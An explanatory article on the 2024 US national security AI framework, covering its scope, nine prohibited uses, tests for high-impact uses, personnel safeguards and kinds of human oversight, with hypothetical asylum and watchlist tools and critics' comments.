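# Human oversight in the 2024 US framework for national security AI

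## What the framework was and which systems it covered

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* was a set of rules that the White House issued on 24 October 2024 for US defence, intelligence and other national security agencies. It addressed who has to check an AI system's output when a soldier, an intelligence analyst or a border official relies on it, and who is accountable for the consequences. The rules banned some uses of AI, attached conditions to others, and made particular officials responsible for ensuring that agencies complied. On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the framework's parent memorandum "and associated guidance" through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

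### Origin and covered agencies

The framework originated in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 on AI across the federal government. Section 4.8 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the National Security Adviser and a deputy chief of staff 270 days to propose a memorandum on AI in national security systems and in military and intelligence work. The memorandum had to contain "specific AI assurance and risk-management practices" for uses that might affect the rights or safety of US persons and, "in appropriate contexts", of others.

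The order led almost a year later to NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024). The memorandum first covers visas for foreign engineers, the testing of commercial models and the theft of trade secrets. Section 4.2, on the government's own use of AI, orders the framework by name and sets out most of its structure: a Chief AI Officer and a governance board in each agency, a list of banned activities, a list of "high-impact" activities with minimum safeguards, a yearly inventory, a waiver process and protection for whistleblowers.

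Section 4.2 also lists the risks the framework was meant to reduce. Some concern a system's operators more than its software. Operators may not understand what the system can and cannot do, and so fail to exercise judgement. Poor training may also leave them prone to "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

NSM-25 required action from the heads of the Departments of State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which acted for the 18 elements of the intelligence community. Any other agency that used AI as part of a national security system was also covered. The definition of a covered agency excludes the Executive Office of the President, so the White House staff who received the agencies' reports did not have to follow the rules. The law firm Covington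 lists two further exceptions, the Government Accountability Office and the Federal Election Commission.

Each department head had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to issue matching guidance to the department's components. An analyst or border official would therefore normally have encountered the framework through this guidance, and anyone judging whether a particular office had complied would need to read both the guidance and the framework.

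### National security systems and the civilian rules

The framework applied to AI used as a component of a national security system, a term that Congress defined in 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6). In Covington's summary, an information system qualifies if it involves any of the following:

- intelligence activities, or code-making and code-breaking related to national security;
- command and control of military forces;
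- equipment integral to a weapon or weapons system;
- the fulfilment of military or intelligence missions;
- information that an executive order or an Act of Congress has classified in the interest of defence or foreign policy.

The test looks to what a system does and what it holds, so one department can run systems on both sides of the line.

Shalanda Young, then director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued the civilian rules on 28 March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10. The memorandum excluded AI in national security systems. The framework covered those systems seven months later, so that every federal use of AI was to fall under either M-24-10 "and its successor policies" or the framework.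 The first successor came on 3 April 2025, when the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced M-24-10. It kept the exclusion word for word, so the boundary between the two sets of rules did not change.

Two hypothetical Treasury tools illustrate which systems the framework covered. The framework governed a model that helps the department's intelligence analysts sort classified reports on a sanctions target, because that model works as part of a national security system. A model that drafts replies to taxpayers' routine questions on an ordinary unclassified system fell under M-24-10 instead, and has fallen under M-25-21 since April 2025.

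Real systems are often harder to classify, and critics raised this problem before the framework existed. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its published reply to comments on the draft of M-24-10, records a worry that an agency could cite a trivial national security purpose to shield AI used in policing or immigration. Other commenters asked about "dual-use systems", which serve both national security and ordinary purposes, or which civilian and intelligence agencies share. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, similarly complained that the final memorandum's exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut" its protections.

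OMB answered that it had no choice, because section 10.1(i) of Executive Order 14110 reserved national security systems for the coming memorandum. It added that an agency could not make the designation lightly, since statute limits the grounds for it and strict cybersecurity controls come with it. The reply is hard to fault legally but less convincing as reassurance, because the burden of those controls deters an agency only from designating a new system. An agency that adds an AI function to a system already designated has already taken on that burden.

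The framework made this dispute less important but did not end it. After October 2024, an agency that stretched the definition moved its AI from OMB's civilian rules to the framework's. The framework was stricter in one respect, because it banned some uses outright, while Covington found no categorical bans in OMB's civilian memoranda. But the agency could still avoid publicity. M-24-10 required most civilian agencies to post an inventory of their AI uses online, whereas the framework's inventory of high-impact uses went to the National Security Adviser.

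OMB wrote no special rule for dual-use systems. The framework's wording partly settles which rules applied to them, because it covered only those functions of a system that relied on AI, not the whole information system. On that reading, a shared translation tool could have come under the civilian rules in one office and the framework in another. Neither the civilian rules nor the framework includes a procedure for resolving disputed cases.

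### What fell outside

The framework covered both old and new AI within national security systems, whether an agency made the AI itself or a contractor built or ran it for the agency. It excluded some activities, and three of these exclusions matter most in practice.

The framework exempted basic and applied research unless its purpose was to develop a particular AI application within the agency. The exemption would apply to a laboratory studying how image classifiers fail in fog, but not to a team building a classifier for its own agency's drones.

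An agency could also test a vendor's product without following the rules, as long as it did so only to decide whether to buy the product and did not otherwise use it in its operations.

The exclusion for controlled testing covered the use of AI to carry out the tests that the framework required. Without it, an agency could not have run a system even to test it, because the framework required testing before use. The framework also encouraged agencies to finish their testing through pilots and limited releases, and a pilot in a working office can affect real people. It is unclear from the text whether such a pilot still counted as "controlled testing conditions", so a careful reviewer would ask whether anyone had acted on the output.

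The remaining exclusions were narrower. The framework did not apply when the government regulated other people's AI, examined an AI product because its provider was a target of enforcement or national security action, or wrote general measurement standards. For AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the framework deferred to a separate Department of Defense policy, Directive 3000.09.

### Legal force

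Agencies had to follow the framework because the President had directed them to, but it was not a statute. A footnote disclaims any right that a person could enforce in court against the government or its staff, and Biden put the same disclaimer in NSM-25. If an agency had wrongly listed a traveller as a suspected terrorist on the strength of an AI output that nobody had checked, the traveller could not have sued over the missing check as a breach of the framework. Any lawsuit would have needed another legal basis, such as the Constitution or an Act of Congress.

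Enforcement stayed inside the executive branch. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) reports the ACLU's objection that national security agencies were "left to police themselves". The framework's text largely supports that objection. The officials who checked an agency's compliance worked for that agency, and the main recipient of reports outside it was the National Security Adviser, who also serves the President. The framework did provide for some unclassified public reports, but these gave the public no power to stop anything an agency did.

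The rules were also easy to change. An update required a meeting of the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, which brings together the second-ranking officials of the main departments. The text required no public notice or consultation and no vote in Congress. Biden wanted rules that could adapt to new technical developments, and a committee can move faster than a legislature, but this also let officials loosen safeguards as quickly as they could tighten them.

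M-24-10 had a firmer legal basis than NSM-25. OMB cited two statutes as its authority, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, and the 2020 Act directs OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI. A new administration could rewrite the civilian rules, as happened in 2025, but the law still required it to issue a memorandum of some kind. NSM-25 was based on Biden's own earlier order, and a later president could withdraw it by signing another memorandum.

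### In the loop, on the loop, and accountable

People often use "human oversight" to mean any of three different demands. A hypothetical example is software that watches a military network and can lock an account that a hacker seems to control.

With a human in the loop, the software can only propose the lock. An officer must actively confirm it, for example by pressing a key, before it takes effect.

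With a human on the loop, the software locks the account by itself while an officer watches and can stop or reverse the action. If the officer does nothing, it goes ahead.

Human accountability requires that an identifiable person answer for the lock, even if nobody was at the screen when it was made.

An arrangement can meet one of these demands and fail another. An officer who confirms every proposal without reading it is in the loop but checks nothing. An officer on the loop has little control if the software acts faster than a person can follow. A commander may be fully accountable for a system that runs unwatched. The commander then has a motive to make the system safe, but nobody is watching to catch an error in time.

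The framework used the phrase "in the loop" once, without defining it, in a ban concerning nuclear weapons, and never used "on the loop". For high-impact uses in general, agencies had to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of decisions and actions based on AI, including by establishing "clear human accountability". This wording is firmest on accountability. The person's role, and whether the system had to wait for that person, depended on what the agency judged appropriate.

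Section 4.2 of NSM-25 calls for human oversight and for a "responsible human chain of command and control" in military operations, but neither phrase amounts to a general rule that a person must approve each action. Parrish and colleagues describe the section as focused on ensuring that a human remains involved in the decision, which suggests a stricter requirement. There is a case for the looser wording, since waiting for confirmation may defeat the purpose of software that blocks an attack within milliseconds. But agencies could meet the requirement in very different ways, some much weaker than others.

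### The four pillars

The framework had four "pillars". Pillar I prohibited some uses of AI, classed others as high-impact, and put decisions about the government's own personnel, such as hiring and dismissal, in a separate category. Pillar II set minimum practices for high-impact and personnel uses, including risk assessment, realistic testing, operator training and human oversight, as well as rules for waiving those practices. Pillar III covered records and supervision, including the yearly inventory, data management, the Chief AI Officer, the governance board and the officials responsible for privacy and civil liberties. Pillar IV required staff training, policies that assigned responsibility for each stage of a system's life, and channels for reporting misuse. Agencies without a Chief AI Officer had until 23 December 2024 to appoint one. All agencies had until 22 April 2025 to begin following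 the minimum practices, but the prohibitions in Pillar I had no grace period.

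## First step: checking whether a use was prohibited

An agency that wanted to use AI in a national security system first had to check whether the use was prohibited. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* listed nine prohibited uses. Testing and supervision could not make a prohibited use permissible, except where the ban itself set conditions. A Chief AI Officer could not grant an exemption either. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that waivers were not available for prohibited uses, and the framework's waiver clause supports this, since it mentions only the minimum practices.

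Before listing specific bans, the framework required agencies to refrain from any use of AI that violated domestic or international law or posed "unacceptable levels of risk", a phrase it left undefined. Department heads also had to add prohibited categories where their missions called for it. They had to publish these additions, although some could go in a classified annex, and they could not remove any of the original nine bans. An official therefore had to check a tool against both the department's list and the White House's.

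### The nine bans

The bans fall into four groups: bans on certain purposes, on certain methods, on taking a person out of a decision, and on acting without meeting stated conditions.

| Type of ban | What agencies could not use AI to do | Words that set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Profile, target or track people for exercising rights under the Constitution and US law, such as free expression, association and assembly | "based solely on" |
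| Purpose | Suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | "unlawfully" |
| Purpose | Disadvantage someone over ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion | "unlawfully" |
| Method | Work out someone's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or political identity from biometric data | "relying solely on" |
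| Removing a person | Decide someone's immigration classification, including asylum, or their entry to the United States | "final determination" |
| Removing a person | Take away the human "in the loop" when a president decides to start or stop using nuclear weapons | "actions critical to informing and executing" the decision |
| Conditions | Detect, measure or infer someone's emotional state | "except for a lawful and justified reason" |
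| Conditions | Estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike | "without" rigorous testing and trained oversight |
| Conditions | Produce and disseminate reports or intelligence analysis that rest solely on AI outputs | "without sufficient warnings" |

All nine prohibitions applied to AI used "with the intent or purpose to" do the thing listed, so an agency's aim mattered as well as the result. Suppose a border agency trains a model to spot forged passports, and the model sends travellers of one ethnic group for questioning far more often than others, though nobody at the agency wanted that. The ban on discrimination would probably not have applied, but it would have if the agency had set the model to score that group as riskier. An unlawful disparity would still have breached the general duty, which did not require intent. If the use was high-impact, the minimum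 practices would also have required the agency to look for harmful bias and reduce it.

The intent wording fits some of the bans badly. For example, an analyst who circulates an AI-written report and forgets to attach the warning does not intend to mislead anyone, so the ban on unlabelled reports, read literally, might not cover the mistake. The framework does not settle whether it does, but the more sensible reading is that the analyst need only have intended to circulate the report. Otherwise, carelessness would excuse the failure the warning was meant to prevent.

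Intent is also hard to establish by inspecting software. The framework required agencies to review every existing or planned use against the definition of a high-impact use, but it didn't require the same review against the bans. It left each Chief AI Officer to set up controls that would keep the agency's AI within the rules. Someone judging whether an office had done this first check would have had to look for evidence of purpose in the contract, the instructions to operators, or the written statement of purpose, which was required for every high-impact use but might not have existed for a low-risk tool.

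### Protected rights, speech and biometrics

The word "solely" narrowed the ban on targeting people for exercising their rights more than any other wording did. For example, an intelligence office might use a model to search social media for people who attend lawful protests against a war, then open a file on each of them. The ban applied if attendance was the only ground. If the office kept only protesters who had also visited a particular country in the past five years, it could argue that the ban did not apply. The framework did not specify how strong the extra ground had to be.

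The word "unlawfully" was different because officials had to consult other law to apply it. Former intelligence officers who write memoirs usually have to submit them for review so that the agency can remove classified passages. Using a model to mark those passages burdens the authors' speech, but the ban did not cover this use because the review is lawful. The ban would have covered using a model to mark unclassified criticism of the agency's director so that reviewers could block it. To distinguish these uses, an official had to know the law on censorship.

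The ban on biometric inference did not refer to other law. Biometric data are measurements of the body, such as a face image, fingerprint or voice recording. An agency could not use software to guess from a photograph alone whether someone was gay, disabled or a member of a religious minority, whatever it planned to do with the answer. But software that combined the photograph with the person's name and neighbourhood did not rely only on biometrics, even if the face contributed most to the guess.

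A use could also fall outside the biometrics ban for the better reason that it used biometric data only to identify someone. For example, software might match a traveller's face to an asylum file in which she had stated her religion. Her religion would then come from the file rather than being inferred from her face.

An inspector would have found it easier to verify "solely" in the biometrics ban than in the ban on targeting protesters. An engineer can check what data a model uses, then remove the name and neighbourhood to see whether its guesses change. If they hardly change, the name and neighbourhood are a pretext. There is no comparable test for an official's reasons for opening a file.

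The biometrics ban mattered partly because the framework covered older technology. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that NSM-25 concentrated on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, while the framework applied to all AI. The framework therefore restricted what an agency could do even with an ordinary face classifier, which is not a frontier model.

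### Emotion detection and AI-written reports

The framework banned detecting emotions except for a "lawful and justified reason", such as the health of consenting government personnel. It therefore allowed an app that tracks stress in military pilots who have agreed to it, but not cameras that score office staff's moods without consent to satisfy their managers' curiosity. Airport cameras that look for frightened travellers are a less clear case. The agency using them would argue that catching smugglers is a lawful and justified reason, and the framework did not say who decided whether a reason was good enough.

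Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, noted the exception in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, a collection of expert comments, but still welcomed the inclusion of emotion detection. He thought it was a positive sign that the government had listed such uses as serious enough to avoid.

The framework prohibited using AI to estimate casualties unless the model had been rigorously tested and trained personnel oversaw it.

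According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said on 9 April 2026 that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement. NSM-25 remained in force for eight weeks after Ellis's statement. The framework allowed a report of this kind if the CIA warned its readers that AI had produced it, and Liang reads the provision the same way. Sending out the same text without indicating its origin would have been a prohibited use under the ban on unlabelled reports.

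To be "sufficient", the warning had to enable a reader to recognise that the report rested solely on AI outputs, as a line at the top of the first page would. A general notice that the agency "may use AI tools" would not meet this requirement.

The word "solely" again weakened the ban, because an analyst who added one paragraph of their own could argue that the report no longer needed a warning, even though its readers would need one almost as much as before. The meaning of "AI outputs" was also open to dispute. If a model summarised cables from human sources, someone could argue that the report was based on the cables and not on AI. That reading is probably wrong, because it would leave the ban with very little to cover, but the framework did not rule it out.

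An agency that put a warning on such a report would still have had to follow the minimum practices, because the framework presumed a use to be high-impact if AI was the sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis.

### Three versions of an asylum tool

The ban on automated immigration decisions shows most clearly how a small change in a tool's role could change its treatment under the framework. Suppose an agency builds a tool for cases involving asylum, which protects people who fear persecution in their home country. The tool draws on classified intelligence and runs as part of a national security system, so the framework applies.

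In its first version, the tool reads the file and issues the decision without an officer looking at the case. This was prohibited, even if the tool only approved the strongest claims, because the ban covered any final determination of a person's classification. The agency would have only a weak argument that a refusal was not "final" if the applicant could appeal to a judge. The ban also used the word "adjudicate", and an official who refuses a claim has adjudicated it even if a judge later reverses the refusal.

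In the second version, the tool recommends approval or refusal and an officer decides, so the ban would not have applied. But the framework presumed a use to be high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced an asylum outcome, as a recommendation on the whole case normally would. The agency could therefore have used the tool only with the minimum practices in place. Breaking Defense (2024) similarly described the framework as requiring human oversight of any AI that assessed eligibility for asylum.

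In practice, these two versions can differ very little. An officer who has two minutes for each case may accept nearly every recommendation from the tool, so that its recommendations effectively determine the outcome even though the officer formally makes the final determination. The framework set no minimum review time and did not require the officer to read the file. An agency that deliberately arranged the work this way arguably intended AI to adjudicate, and so breached the ban. That argument would be much harder to make against an agency that had merely let its officers' caseload grow. The safeguard in such a case was the minimum practice on automation bias, which required the agency to reduce overreliance on the tool.

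In the third version, the tool only translates the applicant's documents into English. This use was not prohibited, because translation does not determine anyone's classification. It was probably not high-impact either, but a mistranslated date can make a truthful applicant seem to contradict herself, and if the officer refuses the claim for that reason, the translation has significantly influenced the outcome. The framework also treated the activities in an appendix to Young's civilian memorandum, M-24-10, as high-impact when they related to immigration, and that appendix may cover some uses of translation. A careful agency would have checked both points before concluding that the tool needed no safeguards.

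The nuclear ban also required keeping a person involved in a decision, so it would have prohibited a system that ordered a launch by itself but not software that schedules repairs at a missile base.

### Whether the bans added anything

Civil liberties lawyers doubted that the list would stop much. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote in Just Security that most of the bans were "very narrowly scoped". She observed that when agencies target people for exercising their rights, they can usually point to some factor besides speech. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU likewise wrote in the same collection that the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI had long got round similar restrictions by citing some further basis, "however vague or unfounded".

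Neither lawyer's comment describes a specific case in which an agency used the word "solely" to get around a prohibition. But the worry is reasonable given Patel's account of Homeland Security, whose own oversight offices failed to check its surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs and its intelligence reports on journalists. DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a line-by-line expert commentary organised at the Atlantic Council, also describes some of the prohibitions as narrowly drafted. Patel and Toomey both contributed to it, so it is weaker corroboration than it seems.

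A related objection is that several bans only repeated existing law. The framework's wording supports this for two of the nine, which banned "unlawfully" suppressing speech and "unlawfully" disadvantaging someone over their race, since unlawful acts were already prohibited. Both bans also repeated the framework's general duty to obey the law, but more narrowly, because they required intent. The ban on targeting people for exercising their rights was arguably not new either, given Toomey's point that similar restrictions had long applied to Homeland Security and the FBI.

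The objection does not apply to the other six prohibitions. An agency that let software decide asylum claims or guess someone's religion from their face would have breached the framework whether or not any statute forbade it. Even under the loosely worded ban on emotion detection, an agency's reason for using it had to be justified as well as lawful.

Repeating the law in an AI policy may still have had some use. It told staff who are not lawyers that the old limits applied to new software, and the framework required channels for operators to report prohibited uses. Toomey counted the ban on unlawfully burdening free speech among the policy's good points. But a ban that depends on the word "unlawfully" is only as strong as the law behind it. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a similar point about NSPM-11.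 It argues that Congress should set the limits on domestic surveillance and that the executive should not decide alone what is unlawful.

The Biden administration defended the bans mainly as a way to speed up adoption. In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), a senior official said that agencies experiment less when they do not know what policy and law allow. Jake Sullivan, then the National Security Adviser, made a similar point in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), saying that "uncertainty breeds caution". He compared the framework to early railway safety standards, which he said had let trains run faster. CSIS suggested that a clear list of prohibited uses also reduces the fear that officials in large bureaucracies have of breaking rules they have never heard of.

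This defence is convincing for some bans and not for others. An engineer who asked whether she could build a tool that recommended asylum decisions would have learned from the framework that she could, with safeguards, so long as an officer decided. An analyst who wanted to circulate an AI-written report would have learned that it needed a warning. But an official who wondered whether a tool "unlawfully" burdened speech still had to ask a lawyer, as before October 2024. The bans that repeated existing law therefore did the least to settle doubts. The railway comparison fails for the same reason, because the word "unlawfully" doesn't specify what to build, as a safety standard does.

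It is unknown whether the list sped up adoption. The official on the press call spoke of an outcome "we've seen" but gave no figures, and CSIS based its argument on how bureaucracies behave and did not measure the effect. The CIA's report shows that an agency could move to fully AI-written analysis while the framework was in force, but not that the CIA would have moved more slowly without it.

Some commentators had the opposite worry, that the list would block too much. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, another think tank, warned in Just Security that competitors such as China would not respect American limits, and he wanted regular reviews to ensure the categories did not unduly restrict useful work. He had little reason to worry, because an agency could avoid most of the bans by keeping an officer in the decision, labelling a report or adding a second source of data. Only the first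 two changes would necessarily have informed a person or given them anything to do.

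## Second step: deciding whether a use was high-impact

If a planned use was not banned, the agency had to decide whether it was high-impact. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* required the minimum practices for high-impact uses and uses affecting federal personnel, but only encouraged them for other uses. Faiza Patel, who considered most of the bans very narrow, wrote in Just Security that the rules on high-impact uses were "more interesting".

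### Two tests

Under the general definition, a use was high-impact if the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks. These could be risks to people's safety, privacy, liberties or rights, or to national security, democratic values or international norms. An official had to judge both how far the decision or action rested on the output and how much harm that decision or action could do. Assigning meeting rooms in a secure building would not qualify, even if the assignments rested entirely on a model's output, because they create no significant risk.

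The framework also listed seven activities and presumed a use to be high-impact if the AI "controls or significantly influences" the outcome of any of them. Officials applying this test did not have to assess the stakes, because the White House had already done so when it chose the activities. The test also required less reliance on the AI, since a score used only to settle close cases can significantly influence an activity without being a principal basis for most of the decisions.

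Both phrases came from the civilian rules, where OMB had already raised the threshold. The White House's *AI in Government Memo draft for public review* (2023) treated AI as affecting people's rights if its output was "a basis" for a decision, and presumed the same of AI that could "meaningfully influence" a listed activity. Some commenters told OMB that its definitions would cover harmless uses. The final memorandum, M-24-10, changed the wording to "a principal basis" and "significantly influence". This made it easier to exclude tools that supply one piece of evidence among many. But a decision can have more than one principal basis, so an agency could not avoid the definition just by pointing to a second important input.

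OMB had also considered using only an exhaustive list, or sorting uses into risk tiers as the European Union's AI Act does. It rejected both, arguing that no list could cover every risky use across the government's many missions and that risk depends heavily on context. The framework adopted OMB's combination of a definition and a "non-exhaustive" list, so officials still had to check a tool against the definition if it was not on the list.

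### Who decided

The framework did not name an official to decide whether a use met the definition of high-impact. The Chief AI Officer had to oversee compliance, and each agency's policies had to identify who assessed risks. An agency could still leave the initial classification to the office that wanted the tool.

That office had an incentive to call the tool low-impact. Doing so would keep the tool out of the yearly inventory sent to the National Security Adviser. Unless the tool affected federal personnel, the office would also avoid the minimum practices without needing a waiver. A Chief AI Officer who waived even one minimum practice had to justify the waiver in writing and report it to the National Security Adviser within three days. The framework required no such report when an agency decided that a use was low-impact, although that decision could remove all the practices at once.

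The civilian rules had stronger safeguards against this. Under Young's M-24-10, only an agency's Chief AI Officer could decide that a use on OMB's list did not meet the definitions, and only after a documented risk assessment of that system in its context. The officer had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days, and the agency generally had to publish a summary. The Brennan Center (2024) pointed out that even these decisions were not subject to external review.

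The framework took the presumption from M-24-10 but left out the procedure for lifting it. This could mean that agencies could not lift the presumption, or that they could lift it without any formal steps. The word "presumed" favours the second reading, since a presumption normally gives way to contrary evidence. A careful agency would have followed M-24-10's procedure anyway, and the framework encouraged agencies to draw on the memorandum's practices.

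Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, proposed in Just Security that the council lead an interagency review of high-impact operations, similar to the reported reviews of targeted killings and offensive cyber operations. The framework did not include such a review. It would have allowed officials with no stake in an agency's risky projects to examine them, but it would have missed any project that the agency had already classified as low-impact.

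The inventory covered only high-impact uses, so anyone checking an agency's classifications could not have used it to see which uses the agency had judged low-impact. The best evidence would have been a dated record showing who compared each tool with both tests and why they reached their answer. The framework did not expressly require such a record for low-impact uses, so whether one existed depended on the agency's own policies.

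### The seven listed activities

The framework did not give a separate reason for each activity, but the wording usually makes the concern clear.

*Real-time biometric tracking.* This entry covered tracking or identifying people in real time, "based solely on biometrics", for military or law enforcement action. For example, soldiers might detain a man minutes after a camera matches his face in a crowd to that of a wanted militant. If the match is wrong, they have no other information that could reveal the mistake, and little time to look for any. The entry would not have covered a search of last week's footage, or an identification that also relied on the man's phone signal.

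*Classifying people as threats.* The framework listed classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, an insider threat or another national security threat. An insider threat is someone who might misuse their access to an organisation, such as an employee who leaks secrets. The entry applied only if the classification informed decisions that could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status, ability to enter or remain in the country, or constitutional rights. It was harder to avoid than the entry on biometrics because it did not include the word "solely" and applied to foreigners as well as Americans.

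The entry on immigration determinations covered tools that fell outside the ban on automated decisions because an officer made the final decision, such as the asylum tool that only recommends an outcome.

The framework presumed that the uses listed in the first appendix to M-24-10 were high-impact if they occurred in the United States, affected US persons, or bore on immigration or entry to the country. The appendix lists 14 purposes that can affect safety and 14 that can affect rights. They include controlling the safety-critical functions of dams and power grids, moving vehicles autonomously, and monitoring social media in law enforcement.

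The framework imported the list, which made it harder for an agency to avoid the civilian safeguards by moving a tool into a national security system. It also made safeguards mandatory for intelligence agencies, which M-24-10 had only encouraged to follow its minimum practices. The appendix includes emotion detection, so an app that tracks consenting military pilots' stress would have been high-impact even though the framework's ban on emotion detection did not cover it.

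Because of its geographical conditions, this entry would often not have covered matching foreigners' faces against a database abroad, although that use could still have met the general definition. M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 on 3 April 2025, 19 days before agencies had to begin the minimum practices. Because the entry did not mention successors to M-24-10, an agency could have argued that it no longer referred to anything. The better reading is that M-24-10's appendix still applied, because the framework used it only as a list of activities.

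*Sensitive chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work.* This entry applied to AI used to design, develop, test, manage or decommission sensitive materials, devices or systems that might be "unintentionally weaponizable". It was meant to cover legitimate work that could help someone build a weapon. For example, a defence laboratory might use a model to propose changes to a virus for vaccine research, and one of those changes might make the virus more dangerous. The entry included chemical and biological data sources because a dataset can be hazardous even if nobody makes the substance it describes.

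*Self-rewriting malicious software.* The framework listed the use of malicious software designed to let AI act "automatically and without human oversight" to rewrite code with a risk of unintended behaviour, spread by itself, or damage or disrupt critical infrastructure. Government hackers may want software that adapts to a target's defences, but if it changes after its release, it may also reach systems nobody meant to attack. The framework allowed agencies to use such software with safeguards. A cyber unit that required an officer to approve each change to the code could have argued that the entry did not apply. This way around the list is less troubling than most because the unit would have had to add human oversight to use it.

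*Finished intelligence produced by AI alone.* Finished intelligence is analysis ready for policymakers, as opposed to raw reports from sources. The entry covered AI as the "sole means" of producing and disseminating it, so no analyst had checked the reasoning before a policymaker read it. A small contribution from an analyst might have been enough to put a use outside the entry, as with the ban on unlabelled reports. The general definition might still have applied if an official relied mainly on the AI's analysis to order a raid.

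### A tool that ranks travellers for a watchlist

Suppose an agency builds a tool that uses classified intelligence to score how likely each person planning to travel to the United States is to be a security threat. Officers use the scores to decide whom to put on a watchlist. In the simplest version, they list almost everyone above a certain score. This use would have met both tests, because the score is a principal basis for a decision that can keep someone out of the country, and the tool significantly influences whether officers classify a person as a threat. Patel also counted watchlisting among the high-impact uses.

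Now suppose the score is one of five inputs, each worth up to 20 points, and officers list anyone who totals at least 60. If a traveller's other four inputs total between 40 and 59, the AI's score can determine whether that person is listed. If many travellers are in this range, the tool significantly influences the outcome and the presumption applies, even though the agency could reasonably argue that one-fifth of the available points is not a principal basis for most decisions. A reviewer should also check whether the five inputs are independent. If one is a rating from an analyst who has already seen the AI's score, the score may in effect count twice.

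In another version, the agency tells officers to consider the whole file, but their decisions match the tool's recommendation in 98 of 100 cases. The officers might be relying on the tool, but an accurate tool and a competent officer should often agree anyway. The agency could test this by having officers decide a sample of files without seeing the score. If they then disagree with the tool in 20 of 100 cases, the score is probably changing their decisions. In that case, the score would at least have significantly influenced the outcome, and if officers mostly deferred to it, it would also have been a principal basis for their decisions.

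The tool might instead only set the order in which officers read the files. If they read every file in full before the travellers depart, the order should have little effect on whom they list. The use would probably not have met the general definition or triggered the presumption for classifying people as threats. But if 1,000 files arrive each day and officers can read only 200, the order determines which 800 files go unread. Even without recommending that anyone be listed, the tool then significantly influences who is put on the watchlist.

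The queue could have been high-impact even if officers read every file. M-24-10's appendix includes "providing immigration-related risk assessments" about people who intend to travel to the United States. Because the listed activity is the assessment itself, a tool that produces the assessment controls the activity's outcome, however little officers rely on it later. The agency might reply that a terrorism score is about security, not immigration, but that argument would be weak if officers used the watchlist to refuse people entry.

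### Uses affecting federal personnel

Liang lists uses affecting federal personnel as a third regulated category, alongside prohibited and high-impact uses. This category covered AI whose output was "a significant basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on a service member, a federal civilian employee or someone with a job offer from the agency. "Significant" is a lower threshold than "principal". For example, an AI-generated performance rating that counts for a quarter of a promotion decision might not be a principal basis for it, but could easily be a significant one.

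The framework automatically presumed that AI affected personnel if it controlled or significantly influenced any of the following:

- hiring decisions, including pay and benefits;
- promotion, demotion or dismissal;
- assessments of job performance, or diagnoses and outcomes concerning physical or mental health.

The definition did not mention applicants who had not yet received an offer, but software that rejects their CVs would arguably still have come under the presumption for hiring decisions. M-24-10's appendix also includes pre-employment screening, so the software would have been high-impact if the agency used it in the United States.

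Agencies had to apply the minimum practices to personnel uses and add four safeguards. For example, if an agency withdrew an analyst's access to classified information because a model had flagged unusual computer activity, it should have consulted staff and their representatives about the model's design and use, told affected people about the model, and obtained their consent. These three duties applied only "as appropriate", and an agency monitoring staff for leaks would probably have argued that asking for their consent was inappropriate.

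The agency also had to tell the analyst that AI had informed the decision against her, as far as law, regulation and policy allowed. If she wanted to dispute the decision, the agency had to provide timely human consideration and a possible remedy "where practicable". The duty to notify her was the firmest of these safeguards, because it did not depend on what the agency thought appropriate or practicable.

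A traveller on a watchlist had no comparable protection under the framework. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU objected in Just Security that the new policy lacked the baseline notice and redress for individuals that OMB's civilian guidance provided. The personnel safeguards applied even to decisions about access to classified information, which weakens any argument that secrecy made notice and appeal impossible.

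### Categories that departments added

Besides adding bans, department heads had to add high-impact and personnel categories "as needed" for their missions. For example, a department that operates satellites might have added AI that steers satellites away from collisions. Department heads were supposed to consider the categories in M-24-10 and had to send their lists to the National Security Adviser.

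Departments had to publish any bans they added, except those in a classified annex. The same rule applied to high-impact categories and any others that departments created for extra oversight. The rule did not specifically mention added personnel categories, although its reference to other categories may have covered them.

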